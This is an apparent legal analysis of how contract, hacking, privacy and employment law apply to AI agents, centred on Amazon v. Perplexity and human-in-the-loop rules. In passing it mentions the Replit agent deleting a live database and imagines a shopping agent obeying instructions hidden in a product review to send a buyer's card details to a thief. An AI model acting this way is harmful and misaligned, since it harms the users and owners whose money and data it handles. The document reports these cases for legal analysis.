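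Baker McKenzie considers the E-SIGN definition of an electronic agent broad enough to cover modern AI agents, and the shopping agent clearly meets it. The share-trading program, which the EU's AI Act excludes because a person wrote its rules, also meets the E-SIGN definition because an electronic agent doesn't have to infer, plan or remember anything.

Whether software counts as an electronic agent also depends on the particular action. The shopping agent is one when it orders a kettle overnight, but arguably not when it fills the basket and waits for the woman to click "buy". California's SB 1106 would have given vendors a reason to add such a button. The law on electronic agents doesn't, because the contract can be valid whether the software or the woman places the order.

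Contracts traditionally require two parties who intend to make a bargain, so a buyer whose software made a contract might try to escape it by arguing that nobody on her side intended it. To remove this doubt, E-SIGN bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it. UETA also provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or what terms they had agreed to.

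E-SIGN applies this rule only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and Baker McKenzie notes that courts must decide when it is. Under UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The store can prove this in any way, including by showing how reliable its password system is. UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and hold whoever uses a tool generally responsible for the results.

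The kettle is therefore the woman's if the agent did what she asked. Neither statute settles whether she is also bound if the agent signed her up for a $15 monthly membership to get free delivery. If a human assistant had done this, a court would apply the law of agency, which distinguishes actual authority (what she allowed the assistant to do) from apparent authority (what her words or conduct led the store to believe she had allowed). Baker McKenzie expects these concepts to focus attention on the permissions and credentials people give their agents. But an electronic agent is not an agent in this traditional sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The store could argue that a correct password made the membership look authorised, and the woman could reply that she had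 authorised only one purchase.

The statutes also have few rules on mistakes. Under UETA, someone who types 11 instead of 1 while buying from a store's software can undo the order if the software gave her no chance to correct the error. She must report the error promptly, deal with the goods as the seller reasonably asks and not have benefited from them. This rule covers only her own errors. If she typed 1 and her software agent ordered 11, she has to rely on the general law of mistake.

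Under general contract law, trades that software makes by mistake can still be binding. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate, which benefited a trading firm called B2C2. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal sided with B2C2. Because B2C2's program had only followed fixed instructions, the judges examined what its programmer had known and believed, and found that he had not known of any mistake. That approach is difficult to apply to an agent that runs on a language model, because no programmer wrote rules for its individual choices.

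UETA's drafters assumed in their comments that an electronic agent stays within its preset programming. They also considered that AI might one day produce agents that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and said courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. They did not say who should bear the loss when such an agent does something nobody intended.

### UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions

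UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Like UETA, the model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. It uses the term "automated system" for a computer system that can carry out actions without a natural person having to review them or intervene. This term avoids confusion with agents in the traditional sense. UNCITRAL intended the model law for systems that use AI as well as those that follow fixed rules.

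Under the model law, the parties to a contract may agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, here the woman who wanted a kettle. But the store cannot rely on an order she could not reasonably have expected if the store knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

An order for 11 kettles would probably bind the buyer, since she might run a small guesthouse. An order for 11,000 kettles to a third-floor flat probably wouldn't, because the store should have noticed the mistake. This divides the risk sensibly because it gives the store a reason to question absurd orders without letting buyers back out of every bad purchase. But it applies only between the buyer and the store. If the developer released the agent knowing that it often misread quantities, the buyer would have to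 rely on other law for a claim against the developer.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The agent also used the woman's password to enter the store's computers, perhaps against the store's wishes. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent of this kind. Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

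Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) to stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. The complaint about secrecy concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. A string that revealed the Assistant would have made it easy to block, and Perplexity chose not to use one.

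Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found "strong evidence" that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon had lost far more than $5,000, including the hours employees spent on tools to block Comet. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had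 collected. Courthouse News reports that the judge thought the hardship to Perplexity acceptable because Comet would still work on other websites. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon paused the order.

Chesney relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about Power Ventures, a company that displayed contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, Power sent promotional messages through Facebook, and it kept sending them after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the CFAA. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Kieran McCarthy (2026) recalls having called Chesney's ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to deal with agents.

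On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Judge Milan Smith (2026) began with the first word of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and he wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

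Even if the Assistant is a tool, the court must still decide whether the user or Perplexity is using it. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so its autonomous actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a buyer's address and card details without making Apple the store's visitor.

The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, since Amazon sends each page to the user's browser and the screenshots come from there. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's computers. Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that Power had "accessed" Facebook. He also found that a case favouring Perplexity was an imperfect match.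 It concerned a browser extension that only recorded what Facebook showed its users, whereas the Assistant seems to do more than collect data.

Two further arguments supported the result. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve any real ambiguity in favour of the defendant. Amazon's reading might also have made ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access.

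The reasoning on California's statute is weaker. That law also applies to a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and a company whose servers send an agent instructions on where to click arguably does so, even if the user does too. Smith accepted that the state definition of access might be broader, but dismissed the claim in a few sentences because he had already found that the user was the one accessing Amazon.

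The judges held only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. They did not decide whether a user's permission is enough when the website objects, whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), or whether a developer might control an agent closely enough to enter a website through it.

The result may therefore depend on where the browser runs. If the woman's agent works inside a browser on her laptop, it closely resembles Comet. If the developer instead runs the browser on its own servers, stores her password there and logs in from there, she might not notice any difference. But the developer's computers would then communicate directly with the store's, and the court's main factual reason for treating the access as hers would no longer apply.

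On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before a larger group of judges, according to the legal writer Kit Yona. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions. The association thought the judges had overlooked evidence that Perplexity controlled the Assistant. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the ruling in place.

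The case continues in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon reportedly alleges that what Perplexity's own servers did was inconsistent with something the company had told the judges. If the servers did more than the judges believed, Amazon could argue that this is the "different record" on which they had declined to rule.

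Amazon has also turned to contract law, which the Ninth Circuit expressly left available. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon alleges Muse does not identify itself and apparently stores customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Muse's users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent breaks Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". That wording puts the customer in breach, and the court's reasoning supports this, because if it is the user who accesses the store, she also breaks its rules.

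### The EU's "virtual assistant"

A large store that shuts out other companies' agents can also affect competition, particularly if it sells an agent of its own, as Amazon does. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms. One of the services it covers is the "virtual assistant", software that can process "demands, tasks or questions" and, based on them, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices".

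The definition describes much of what a consumer agent does, although the legislators were thinking of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The shopping agent, for example, receives a task and connects its user to a store. The definition doesn't require autonomy, so it also covers an assistant that asks before every step. It fits the returns agent less well, because that agent mostly gives customers access to the shop's own service. A coding agent that only edits files may not provide access to anything else.

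A company whose service meets the definition has no duties under the Act until the European Commission designates it as a gatekeeper for that service. The Commission normally does so if the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company has an EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion. A gatekeeper's duties concern fair competition, such as letting users change a default assistant. The Act was not meant to cover a small company's agent with access to thousands of bank accounts, and would not apply to it. The Commission's first designations, in September 2023, included no virtual assistants.

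In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. The legal basis was Google's existing designation for Android, so the Commission didn't have to decide whether Gemini is a "virtual assistant" under the Act. A ruling on that question would be more useful to makers of agents, because it would show how the definition applies to software that does far more than the voice assistants of 2022.

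Even so, the Act gives shopping agents no general right to enter a store. It requires gatekeepers to provide a user's data to third parties that the user has authorised, and Amazon's marketplace is a designated service. In Europe, an agent's developer could therefore request the customer's order history, but the duty to share data does not cover placing a new order.

### Who counts as a person in California

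Smith inferred from the word "whoever" that the CFAA does not apply to software as a person. California has now made the same point explicit for seven state laws on public participation, including those on public records, open meetings and environmental review. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill, Senator Cabaldon's SB 1159, on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for bills signed this year. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, still excludes AI systems, agents and robots from "person" and similar terms.

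The bill followed a campaign against a plan to phase out gas appliances in southern California. In 2025 the region's air-quality agency received at least 20,000 emails that the platform CiviClick had generated with AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they knew nothing about the messages. The agency's board rejected the plan.

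Excluding AI from the definition of "person" would have done little about those emails, because each one carried a human name. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that the bill would create barriers to participation without really addressing fraud. The committee proposed two changes that appear in the final text, one of which prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person contacted a government agency. This fits the harm much better, because an official would have to prove a false claim about a human being, not how autonomous the software was. But the new section sets no penalty of its own.

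The other change protects people who use agents for their own participation, including people with disabilities who use assistive technology. The amount and frequency must be "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". If the woman lived in California and told her agent to request one planning file, the request would clearly be hers. If the agent sent a thousand requests overnight, she would lose this explicit protection, but the statute sets no numerical limit and does not specify whether the agency could ignore the requests. The clause covers only natural persons, so a newspaper company that uses an agent to request records can't rely on it.

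Officials may use a "disclosure verification tool" to check for AI. California law requires large AI developers to offer these tools, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says they detect audio, images and video from the developer's own systems, so they might expose a fake witness at an online hearing but would not help officials check 20,000 emails for AI.

SB 1159 does not define "autonomous agent", but this matters little because no AI system counts as a person, whether or not it is an autonomous agent. In the Public Records Act, the exclusion also covers "other nonhuman entities". Read literally, that phrase would include corporations, but the same section lists corporations as persons, and a court would surely follow the list.

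The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that Cabaldon added a clause to prevent lawyers from concluding that AI might be a person under other statutes. The committee also cites a federal appeals ruling that only natural persons can be inventors on patents, and US Patent Office guidance that compares AI systems to laboratory equipment.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This limits how far a company that calls its agent a tool to avoid regulation can rely on the agent's autonomy when it is sued. Baker McKenzie reads the law as rejecting the idea that an AI's autonomy breaks the chain of responsibility.

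The law does not make defendants automatically liable. They can still present evidence on causation, on whether they could have foreseen the harm and on other people's share of the fault. Suppose the shopping agent follows instructions hidden in a product review and sends the woman's card details to a thief. Its developer cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted the attack or that she ignored a warning. Arguing that the attack was unpredictable may come close to the forbidden autonomy defense, because developers often cannot predict what an autonomous system will do. Courts will have to separate the two, perhaps by asking what testing would have revealed.

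AB 316 would not have defeated Perplexity's main argument in the Amazon case either, because Perplexity attributed the Assistant's actions to the user and the statute still lets a defendant blame another person.

These laws have different purposes, but none holds software responsible for its own acts. The contract statutes bind a person, the CFAA applies to the person who accessed the computer, and AB 316 stops defendants from shifting responsibility to the machine. A June 2026 executive order similarly directs federal prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI agents for hacking, according to Baker McKenzie. The definition of an agent therefore matters less, because a court that knows who is responsible for an order placed by software can usually decide the case without deciding how autonomous the software was.

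However, these rules mostly operate after something has gone wrong. They don't require the shopping agent's developer to test it, keep logs or set a spending limit, and a safety regulator could not use them to demand any of these. The prospect of a lawsuit may still encourage a developer to take these precautions, but less so if each customer's loss is too small to be worth suing over. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon presented evidence that the Assistant created security risks. The Ninth Circuit considered this evidence only when deciding whether Amazon needed an injunction, and found it weak, partly because Amazon's own expert reportedly could not fully reproduce the risks. Even strong evidence would not have helped show that Perplexity had "accessed" the store, because safe and unsafe agents enter it in the same way.

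## When a human in the loop takes a system out of scope

Unlike the laws on contracts and hacking, privacy and employment laws can impose duties, such as telling people that software will assess them, before an agent causes trouble. But several of these laws apply only when a decision is automated enough, so a company may be able to avoid them by having an employee, often called a "human in the loop", approve what the software proposes.

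### How automated a decision must be

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing someone a loan is the usual example. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. On a literal reading of "solely", a bank could avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign each refusal.

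The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* made it harder to take a system out of scope by putting a human in the loop. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. Banks use these scores when deciding whether to lend. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could argue that it had decided nothing, and the bank could point to the employee who signed the refusal letter.

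The court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a bank "draws strongly" (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons). Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, describes two of the court's arguments. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. People are entitled to an explanation of the logic behind an automated decision, and SCHUFA would not have owed them one if its score were only a preparatory step.

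The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. Under the ruling, a vendor whose agent ranks borrowers may be making the decisions itself if its customers nearly always follow the ranking. It is less clear whether the ruling applies when a bank overrules one score in five, because "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold.

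The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics. The Act's rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, advises that a merely formal check is not enough and that a competent person should review the decision properly and without delay.

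The Act also lets a minister specify when human involvement counts as meaningful and when it doesn't, which could make the law much easier to enforce. If regulations stated that approving a hundred loan refusals an hour is not meaningful involvement, an inspector could use timestamps to prove that a reviewer had worked at that rate. But the Act reduced what a company has to do once a decision counts as automated. The strictest limits now mainly protect sensitive data, such as health records. For most other significant decisions, the company may let software decide if it informs the person, hears their side, and lets them contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

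Parliament chose a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision. Nobody has to use the opportunity, so an email offering it to an officer might be enough, even if the officer never opens it.

California narrowed its test during drafting. According to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first proposed to cover technology that makes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitate[s]" it. The last category would have included many tools that only advise. Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, and the final regulations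 cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making.

Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the final wording, under which technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who clicks "approve" without opening the file fails the second condition, even if they are well trained and have full authority.

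The CPPA also dropped the term "AI" from the regulations, and one commenter feared that companies would avoid the rules by calling their software AI. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that fits the definition, including AI. Relabelling an agent therefore doesn't take it out of scope, though a customer can do so by adding a qualified reviewer. According to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*, people can opt out only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. An applicant whose file gets a proper human review has no right under these rules to opt out of the software's use.

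### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado's first AI act, which dealt with "high-risk" systems, never took effect in that form. President Trump criticised it in an executive order in December 2025, a large AI developer sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on the developer's side (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, which will apply from 1 January 2027 unless x.AI's lawsuit delays it.

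The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is narrower in several ways, but a human approver doesn't take a system out of its scope. The bill covers technology that "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision in one of seven fields, including jobs, housing, loans and health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending people. A system can meet this test even if a manager studies every file.

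Under Colorado's rules, someone who gets a bad outcome can ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide if commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, authority and access to the main evidence, and must be someone who "does not default to the system output". In California, by contrast, having a good reviewer takes the system out of the rules.

The Colorado test exempts a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, draft or route information for human review. This is a weak point, because a summary can settle a decision without giving a score. If an agent's summary of a CV leaves out the applicant's best job, the manager may reject a strong candidate and believe the choice was entirely human. Another exemption in the same law also covers summarising information, but only if the system produces no recommendation or other inference that materially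 influences the outcome. A court could read the two exemptions together, and the attorney general may issue rules on what "materially influence" means.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the law department's work in the first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

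New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, concerns only hiring and promotion. It covers software that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" an employer's discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that meet this test: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

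| Law | A decision is automated enough if | What takes the system out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | It rests "solely" on automated processing, including a score that another company follows closely | A person who really decides |
| UK, 2025 Act | It has "no meaningful human involvement" | Meaningful involvement, which a minister may define |
| California, CPPA regulations | Software replaces or substantially replaces the human decision | A reviewer who understands the output, checks other information and can change the result |
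| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Only a reduction in the software's influence |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The output is the only factor, the weightiest factor or overrules a person | Giving another factor at least as much weight |

### Forty choices and one approval

Suppose a hotel group uses an agent to hire a receptionist, and 300 people apply. The agent works through the applications like this:

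1. It turns the job advertisement into eight criteria and gives each one a weight, which makes sixteen choices.
2. It decides how to treat nine kinds of awkward application, such as those with a foreign diploma or a two-year gap in employment.
3. It sets a minimum score, which eliminates 240 people.
4. It writes six questions for the remaining 60 and gives them 48 hours to reply. Another 22 people miss the deadline and drop out.
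5. It decides how to mark the answers to each of the six questions.
6. It picks one of the 38 people left and drafts an offer.

The agent has now made forty choices. The hotel's manager reads the chosen application, likes it and clicks "approve". The hotel's records show one hiring decision, under the manager's name.

If the decision is the choice to hire this receptionist, a manager with full authority made it. But the other 299 applicants also received a decision, and the manager saw none of their applications. If a woman lost her place because the agent gave little credit for her Polish diploma, no person ever considered her.

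The SCHUFA judgment helps her in the EU, because the court considered the score that had determined the last step, not only the last step itself. A data protection authority could argue that the hotel draws strongly on the agent's minimum score. That case would be easier to make than the one against SCHUFA, since no one at the hotel could have departed from the score without seeing the applications below it. The choice of a 48-hour deadline is harder to fit into the judgment because a deadline isn't a score, even though it eliminated 22 people.

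In Britain, the hotel would say that the manager's involvement was meaningful, and it may have been in the decision to hire the successful applicant. The rejected woman would answer that the involvement must be meaningful in the decision about her. California's second condition supports the same argument, because the manager did not analyse any information about her. In Colorado she would not need this argument, since the agent's output plainly affected who got the job. In New York City the hotel might claim that the manager's impression counted for more than the agent's ranking, which could be true of the final choice but not of the 240 eliminations.

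The woman therefore has a fairly good case in principle in all five places, but she would have difficulty finding out that the 26th choice eliminated her and that nobody reviewed it. The hotel may not know either, if the harness stores the final ranking but not the criteria behind it.

A cautious hotel would add a second approval, in which the manager sees the eight criteria and the minimum score before the agent applies them. This would be an improvement, because someone might notice the problem with foreign diplomas. It would also strengthen the hotel's claim that a human decided, even if the manager only glanced at the screen. The question of human oversight will come up again under the AI Act's separate duties for hiring systems, which begin in December 2027.

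### Whether the approval is real

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking, and psychologists have observed it in pilots and doctors. The finding in the SCHUFA case is consistent with it, since banks were free to lend to people with low scores but almost always refused them. A bank may instead have had a policy of following the score because it thought the score was accurate. In either case, the employee's presence changed very few outcomes.

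For the same reason, a high approval rate on its own is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are mistakes, a perfect reviewer approves 980 (98%) and a reviewer who never reads anything approves all 1,000 (100%). An inspector who looked only at the rates would see little difference between the two reviewers.

An inspector would learn more if the company planted mistakes. If it slips 50 plainly wrong requests into a month's work, a perfect reviewer will reject all 50 and an inattentive one will reject none. The time spent on each request also helps, particularly when it is too short to read the file. The company controls both kinds of evidence, but none of the five laws explicitly requires it to collect them. Colorado requires companies to keep, for three years, the records needed to show compliance, and these might include evidence of how reviewers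 worked.

The time needed for review makes the problem worse. If the hotel's manager spent three minutes on each of the 300 applications, the job would take fifteen hours, and the hotel bought the agent to avoid that work. Companies will naturally put the human where approval takes the least time, usually at the end, when only one name is left. A reviewer at that point can stop a bad appointment but can't rescue a good applicant whom the agent eliminated on the first day.

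An agent's actions are also harder to review than a credit score. A loan officer receives one number and can compare it with the applicant's payslips. Someone who supervises an agent may be asked to approve one step, such as sending six questions to 60 people, without seeing what led to it or what will follow. Each step can look reasonable by itself. In the study by Shome and colleagues mentioned earlier, some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, which suggests that users may not recognise when their approval matters.

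### Harm without a decision about a person

All these thresholds require a decision about someone. When the Replit coding agent deleted a live database, it made no decision about any of the executives whose records it erased, so Article 22 would not apply, however little human involvement there was. The GDPR's rules on securing personal data might apply, but they apply equally when an employee deletes the data by mistake.

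Colorado's wording covers slightly more, because a consequential decision can be an "action" about a consumer. If the hotel's agent deletes one application as fraudulent, that action is about the applicant and affects her access to a job. If the agent wipes the applications database while trying to free up disk space, all 300 applicants lose their chance at the job, but the action isn't about any of them.

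Much of what agents do is even further from being covered by these laws. An agent can pay a false invoice, publish a company's source code or break into a stranger's server without assessing anybody. The shop's returns agent does make decisions about people when it refuses refunds, but refusing a refund on a £30 kettle is unlikely to count as significant in Britain or the EU, and it doesn't fall within any of Colorado's seven fields.

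Colorado's law also leaves out some decisions that clearly concern a person. It exempts activities related to fraud prevention technology, so a bank whose agent freezes a customer's account over a suspicious transfer can argue that it has no duties under this law, even if the customer can't pay rent that week. The legislature probably had good reasons, since explaining the freeze could help real fraudsters. The customer may still have rights under other laws.

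These laws aim to protect privacy and prevent discrimination, and their limits are a problem only if a government treats them as its rules for agents in general. Lowering the threshold for automation, as Colorado did, brings in many of the systems that human approval would otherwise exclude, but it still doesn't cover the deleted database. China's three classes of decision cover more than decisions about people, but the document that contains them doesn't bind companies.

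### Employers who judge their own coverage

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the longest record of what happens when companies decide for themselves whether their software is automated enough to be covered. An employer that uses a covered tool must get an independent "bias audit" every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.8, and American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. The law requires employers to publish this ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

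For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for these documents in late 2023 as job seekers would, searching the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses.

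Wright and colleagues reject the conclusion that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might use one without giving it much weight, might have sent its notices by email, or might be hiding a bad result. An outsider can't tell which, so the researchers call the situation "null compliance". Two employers can use the same model and have different duties if only one tells its recruiters to give the interview more weight than the model's output.

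When the researchers asked employers directly, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool.

Employers might reply that few of them use such tools, and there is some evidence for this. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had avoided the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. If this response is common, the law is changing behaviour in a way that doesn't show up in a count of published audits.

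Low use cannot be the whole explanation, however. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then decided not to publish the audit. These employers had a reason to withhold it, because a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The published results are also consistent with employers withholding poor ratios. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while auditors believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level.

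Later figures are also inconclusive. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The difference may suggest low compliance, but tracking software may only store CVs, and not every large company hires in New York. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers use a covered tool, and the law doesn't require anyone to report that.

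### What the city checked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, waited mainly for complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Most applicants could not know that software had rejected them, so they would rarely have had reason to call.

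The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, for instance in the auditors' independence or the data they used. Because all of these companies had published audits, neither figure covers employers that had decided the law did not apply to them, and the definition matters most for those employers.

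The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The claim about non-compliance is weak, because an agency that examines only companies with published audits is unlikely to find companies without them. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

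The department has since become more active. Sam Levine, former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day. To fine an employer that has posted nothing, the department would first have to show how much weight the employer's recruiters give to the software's score. The department has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools more, which could supply that evidence.

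## Duties that depend on the purpose of a system or the power of a model

An employer in New York can avoid Local Law 144 by giving an interview more weight than the software's score. Employers can't avoid the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems this way, because those duties depend on what a system is for. The Act regulates the models inside the systems separately, and its heaviest duties for models depend on how powerful a model is. Both approaches are hard to apply to agents, because an agent's purpose may be whatever its user asks for, and its power comes partly from its tools and from the way several models work together.

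### Risk classes and intended purpose

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It sets extensive duties for high-risk systems and lighter transparency duties for systems that interact with people or generate content. It sets almost none for the rest, which the European Commission estimated at 85% of all systems while preparing its proposal.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. The second is to have an intended purpose listed in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The list includes ranking job applicants but not deciding refunds.

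The provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. A regulator can therefore classify a system largely from paperwork, before anyone has used it. The provider must also know the class before selling the system, because a high-risk system must already have risk management, logging and human oversight when it reaches the market.

Adding a human approver, such as the hotel manager who approves the agent's chosen receptionist, doesn't change a system's risk class, since the European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter what a system is for. A provider can claim an exemption if its system only does narrow procedural or preparatory work, or improves work that a person has already finished. But a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, and ranking applicants is profiling, so the hotel's hiring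 agent is high-risk.

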